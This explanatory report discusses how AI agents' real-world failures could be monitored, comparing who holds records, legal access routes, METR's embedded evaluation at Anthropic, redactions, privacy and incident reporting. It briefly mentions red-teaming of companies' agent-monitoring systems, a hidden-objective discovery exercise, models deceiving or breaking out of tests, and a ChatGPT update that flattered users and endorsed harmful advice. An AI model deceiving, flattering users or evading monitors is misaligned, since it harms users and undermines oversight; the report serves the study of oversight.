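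Outside evaluators can test the monitoring itself. According to METR's *Updates*, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents, and later a METR employee and one from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises found new weaknesses. Similar tests could estimate what share of failures a monitor misses, but evaluators normally work by invitation.

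Academic researchers have the most experience separating an agent's effect from everything else that changed, but Stein and colleagues note that these researchers can often use only public sources. The timber merchant, by contrast, is the first to know that the money has not arrived but does not know why.

| Monitor | What it can see | Legal power | Skill | Independence | Reason to look away |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
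| Model provider | Requests from many customers' agents | Controls its own records, within its contracts | High | Low | Bad results hurt sales |
| Deployer | Whole sessions of its own agent | Controls its own records, within its contracts | Varies widely | Low | Refunds, lawsuits, lost customers |
| Receiving service | Completed and reversed actions | Sets conditions for using its service | High on fraud, lower on agents | Fairly high | Blame for accepting bad payments |
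| Regulator | Whatever it may demand | Can compel and fine within its remit | Often thin | High, unless its government promotes the industry | Few staff, political pressure |
| Statistical office | Survey answers and public records | Can compel answers in some countries | High on surveys, lower on agents | High | Reluctance to burden firms |
| Outside evaluator | What a company agrees to show | Usually none | High | Mixed | Fear of losing access |
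| Academic researcher | Mostly public data | Little, outside a few special laws | High on cause and effect | Usually high | Need for company data or funding |
| Affected person | The outcome | Can complain or sue | Low on agents | High, but may seek compensation | Little, if they know an agent was involved |

### Five routes to the records

| Route | Status in December 2026 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
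| Voluntary agreement | In use | Companies choose whether to take part |
| Compulsory statistical survey | Power in force in the UK | Firms can report only what they recorded |
| Access for approved researchers | In force in the EU for the largest online platforms | Would need a new law to cover agents generally |
| External auditors | Voluntary pledge, due by 31 December | The pledge covers only a few large companies |
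| Evaluators inside companies | Voluntary at Anthropic; a draft US bill would use government evaluators | Neither covers deployers or banks |

Voluntary agreements are quick and flexible. The UK and US governments first used them to test models before release. Stein and colleagues suggest extending them to data from real use, but warn that the companies that share the most may not be typical. Suppose ten companies sell accounting agents, and each agent makes a million payments a month. Five of the companies lose one payment a month and five lose ten, so the true average is 5.5. If four of the careful companies and one of the careless ones share their figures, the average in the data is 2.8, and more detail from the same five companies would not correct it.

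The UK's Office for National Statistics can require businesses to supply specific data under the Digital Economy Act 2017, which Stein and colleagues propose as a model for AI. The office could use this power to survey a random sample of deployers, asking how many payments their agents made, how many a person approved and how many somebody reversed. But a company that keeps no log can truthfully answer that it knows of no failures, and the office has to know enough about agents to ask the right questions. Payment companies already give the office aggregated data voluntarily. If transfers carried an agent identifier, that data could include agents' share of payments.

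The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from platforms to study "systemic risks" in the EU, such as harm to elections or public health. Researchers have no such right for most agent records. A researcher applies to a national authority, which checks that the applicant is independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. If the authority approves, the platform must provide the data, though it can ask for changes to the request to protect security or trade secrets.

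This right applies only to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The number of users would be a poor threshold for agents, because an accounts agent with 10,000 customers may move a great deal of money. A threshold based on payments would suit such an agent better. A request to one company would produce only part of the record, so researchers would need a right to data from both the software company and the bank.

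In the US, outside access depends mainly on company promises. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that companies pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI) in September. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December.

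How much the public learns will depend on what the auditors examine. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, distinguish an audit, which checks results, from assurance, which also examines how an organisation produces them. An audit of the accounts agent might confirm that the log contains three lost payments. Assurance would also involve checking whether telephone complaints reach the log. Kim and colleagues tried their assurance method on a document-tagging tool and a housing-allocation tool and found problems specific to each. These two cases are encouraging but do not show that the method would work for agents.

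The SAFE AI Act would go further and place government evaluators inside AI companies, though it is still a discussion draft, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). A company could not dismiss these evaluators the way it could end a voluntary arrangement. But evaluators inside a model provider would still not see whether the timber merchant was paid.

A less intrusive proposal is a government register of the most capable models. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers file confidential entries before release and update or confirm them twice a year. Each entry would include a summary of how the developer monitors the model in use. Officials would learn which companies monitor their models and how, but the summary would not have to include the findings.

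### What METR asked for and what it received

In July 2026 METR described the questions that outside investigators should answer after an agent seriously violates human intent, the access they might need and how to share what they find. METR has also published a proposal for telling the public more about the risk that developers lose control of advanced AI. A transcript covers only one occasion, so it cannot show how often an agent would repeat the behaviour. Investigators could learn more from a model's checkpoints, which are copies saved during its training. They could test earlier and later checkpoints many times in the same situation to find out when a behaviour first appeared and how often it recurs.

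Some evidence suggests that access to a developer's internal material matters. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without that data failed. A single exercise with so few teams does not show how much access a typical investigation needs.

The terms of METR's access have varied between projects. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in February and March 2026 for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only Anthropic's internal report to work from. Anthropic could have redacted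 their review or vetoed its publication, but did neither.

In October Anthropic began giving six METR staff access similar to an employee's, with company hardware, a place to work and nearly the same internal tools as its own risk assessors, according to a Japanese news report (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). The report adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

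METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic could still remove information from what METR published, and in November it removed a great deal. The study did not cover customers' agents, but the same terms would affect a study that did.

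METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the confidential details "could accelerate other AI developers".

Readers can still examine part of the case. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An outside statistician can dispute METR's choice of analysis, but has to rely on METR's account of what the redacted evidence adds. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are.

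The access also let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In August the company had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models at the time was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

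Redactions alone do not show that a company is hiding something embarrassing. When METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, it examined non-public evidence and found the redactions justified on balance. An evaluator who has seen the full text can at least tell the public whether the company's stated reason for redacting it is credible.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, it is too close to the companies, and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges notes that an accountant with comparable ties might have to decline an audit.

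METR's November reports weaken part of this criticism, because METR published a conclusion less favourable to Anthropic than the company's own and disclosed the redactions. METR had also raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August, which should reduce any financial dependence on the companies. But Gyges is right about authority. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisors for being inconvenient, whereas Anthropic's arrangement with METR rests on the company's own commitment.

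### Studying records without handing them over

The simplest way to protect records is to publish only totals, but readers cannot use totals to answer questions that the publisher did not anticipate. Suppose the software company reports that a person approved 200,000 of a million payments and that ten of the million led to losses. If it does not report how many of those ten were approved, nobody can tell whether approval helps. If all ten were approved, the loss rate is 50 per million with approval and zero without it. If none were, the rate is zero with approval and 12.5 per million without it.

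A researcher could answer this question by sending the company a program to run on its own computers and getting back only the result. Anthropic's pilot worked roughly this way, with outside groups writing questions for Claude to answer about users' conversations. The company would need to limit such queries or add random noise to the answers, because comparing the answers to two nearly identical queries can reveal one workshop's payments.

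The researcher also cannot see whether the company left records out. One possible check is to make 300 payments through ordinary-looking accounts and later test whether the program finds them all. If the log omitted 1% of payments at random, the chance of finding all 300 would be about 5%. The check fails if the company recognises the test accounts, or if it leaves out only the payments that went wrong.

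A secure research room gives researchers more freedom. Staff remove names from the records before approved researchers use them, and check every result before it leaves the room. If both the bank and the software company supplied their records, a researcher could link the two sets and investigate a pattern nobody had expected. But names are much harder to remove from the emails and invoices in an agent's log than from a table of payments. A secure room also doesn't help individual victims, because a researcher who finds an unpaid supplier normally cannot identify it.

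Users can also donate their records. Stein and colleagues give WildChat, the public collection of chats, as an example. Donated logs can include the full text of a session, which helps researchers study how an agent went wrong. But like a trial with a thousand workshops, they would cover too few payments to measure rare losses. Workshops that volunteer may also supervise their agents more closely than others do. A workshop can consent to share its own instructions, but its logs also contain the emails and bank details of the merchant, who has not consented.

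### Reports from people who hold no logs

The merchant has no log to donate, but it can report what happened. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) develops a proposal, first published in 2025, for collecting such reports. People affected by a particular AI system describe their experiences, an administrator combines the reports over time, and certain patterns lead to action. The administrator could be the company that runs the system, an organisation using it, or an outsider such as a government or non-profit. Dai and colleagues know of no such mechanism in mainstream use for AI.

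The US system for reporting side effects of vaccines already works like this. If reports of heart inflammation after a certain vaccine become more frequent than usual, officials investigate that vaccine and that side effect. The AI Incident Database does not meet the definition, because it collects news about many systems and cannot provide a detailed picture of any one of them.

Informal reporting by users worked in April 2025, after OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Users complained online that the chatbot endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues point out that this problem affected many people and produced funny or alarming posts. A complaint from a supplier whose customers' agents pay three days late is unlikely to attract the same attention.

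An administrator can look for patterns even without knowing how often people use an agent. Suppose suppliers send 200 reports about the accounts agent, of which 60 concern payments to the wrong account. For all other accounts agents together, the figure is 100 out of 1,000. Drug regulators use a measure called the proportional reporting ratio for this comparison:

(60 / 200) ÷ (100 / 1,000) = 30% ÷ 10% = 3

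Payments to the wrong account make up three times as large a share of the complaints about this agent, which is a good reason to investigate. If suppliers report only one problem in ten, whatever its type, the ratio stays the same. But we can't tell from the ratio whether the agent misdirects one payment in a thousand or one in a million. The ratio would also rise if the software company fixed the agent's other faults, because misdirected payments would then make up a larger share of the remaining complaints.

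A harder problem with agents is that many affected people do not know what to report. The form should therefore ask the merchant for the customer's name and the invoice number, not the name of the agent. The administrator could then ask the bank and the software company whether an agent was involved. A government administrator might have the legal power to make them answer, while a non-profit would have to rely on them to answer voluntarily. Fraudsters and competitors could also send false reports, so the administrator would have to check some reports before accusing anyone.

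### Privacy, trade secrets and public knowledge

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues for publishing evidence as well as conclusions, so that companies can copy methods that work elsewhere, outside scientists can interpret the data for themselves, and everyone can judge whether the evaluators did a good job. Cotra, who worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation, accepts that trade secrets and limited staff time make full openness impossible. Even the report on that investigation did not include the researchers' prompts or code.

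There are serious reasons for secrecy. Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors, and that other details, such as those about computing and training, are commercially sensitive. If publishing the commercial details would speed up rival developers, it could also increase the risks that evaluators are there to assess. Every outsider with access is another possible target for thieves. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its systems, although METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

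Too much secrecy also causes problems. Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety where governments have promised companies full confidentiality for monitoring data. They also suggest that publishing limited data about AI use could help competition, although the companies that hold the data would lose an advantage.

Privacy and trade secrets should be handled differently. A company can choose to reveal its own trade secrets, and many secrets about models lose their value within a year or two, so delayed publication may be a fair compromise. The merchant's bank details remain sensitive, and the software company has no right to disclose them, so they should be kept in a secure room or left out of the data.

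The public often does not need either kind of secret. Publishing the number of lost payments per million would not reveal how the company trained its agent or whom its customers paid. The company may still object, because a high figure could send customers to a competitor. That would hurt the company, but it is also one of the main reasons for publishing the figure. The stronger objection is that publication would reward companies that search less carefully and so find fewer losses. An outside estimate of how many losses each company misses would reduce this unfairness.

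### Who would do what

| Proposal | Supplies the records | Studies them | Acts on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues' linked monitoring | Model hosts, deployers, people who report incidents | Governments, with outside researchers | Governments |
| METR's and Cotra's open investigations | AI companies | Outside evaluators, then other scientists | Companies, and eventually whoever sets common standards |
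| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The company | Evaluators the company has chosen | The company |
| McKernon and colleagues' register | Model developers | Government officials | Regulators |
| The draft SAFE AI Act | AI companies | Government evaluators on site | A federal regulator |
| Dai and colleagues' individual reporting | Affected people | The administrator | The administrator |

Four of these proposals rely on the companies that make models. That makes sense for studying a model's tendency to deceive or break out of a test, because those companies have the transcripts and checkpoints. It is much less useful for finding out how many suppliers go unpaid, because deployers and banks hold those records. Stein and colleagues' proposal comes closest to covering both, but it would need to add the services that agents act on.

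For the accounts agent, a statistical office seems best placed to join the software company's records with the bank's, because it can keep both confidential and may be able to compel an answer. Outside evaluators could then estimate how many failures the company's own monitoring misses, and suppliers' reports could alert them to problems missing from both sets of records. Someone would have to pay for this work. Stein and colleagues warn that industry-funded monitoring can be poor without the right incentives. METR's $71 million could support detailed work at a few model providers, but not at every company that rents out an accounts agent.
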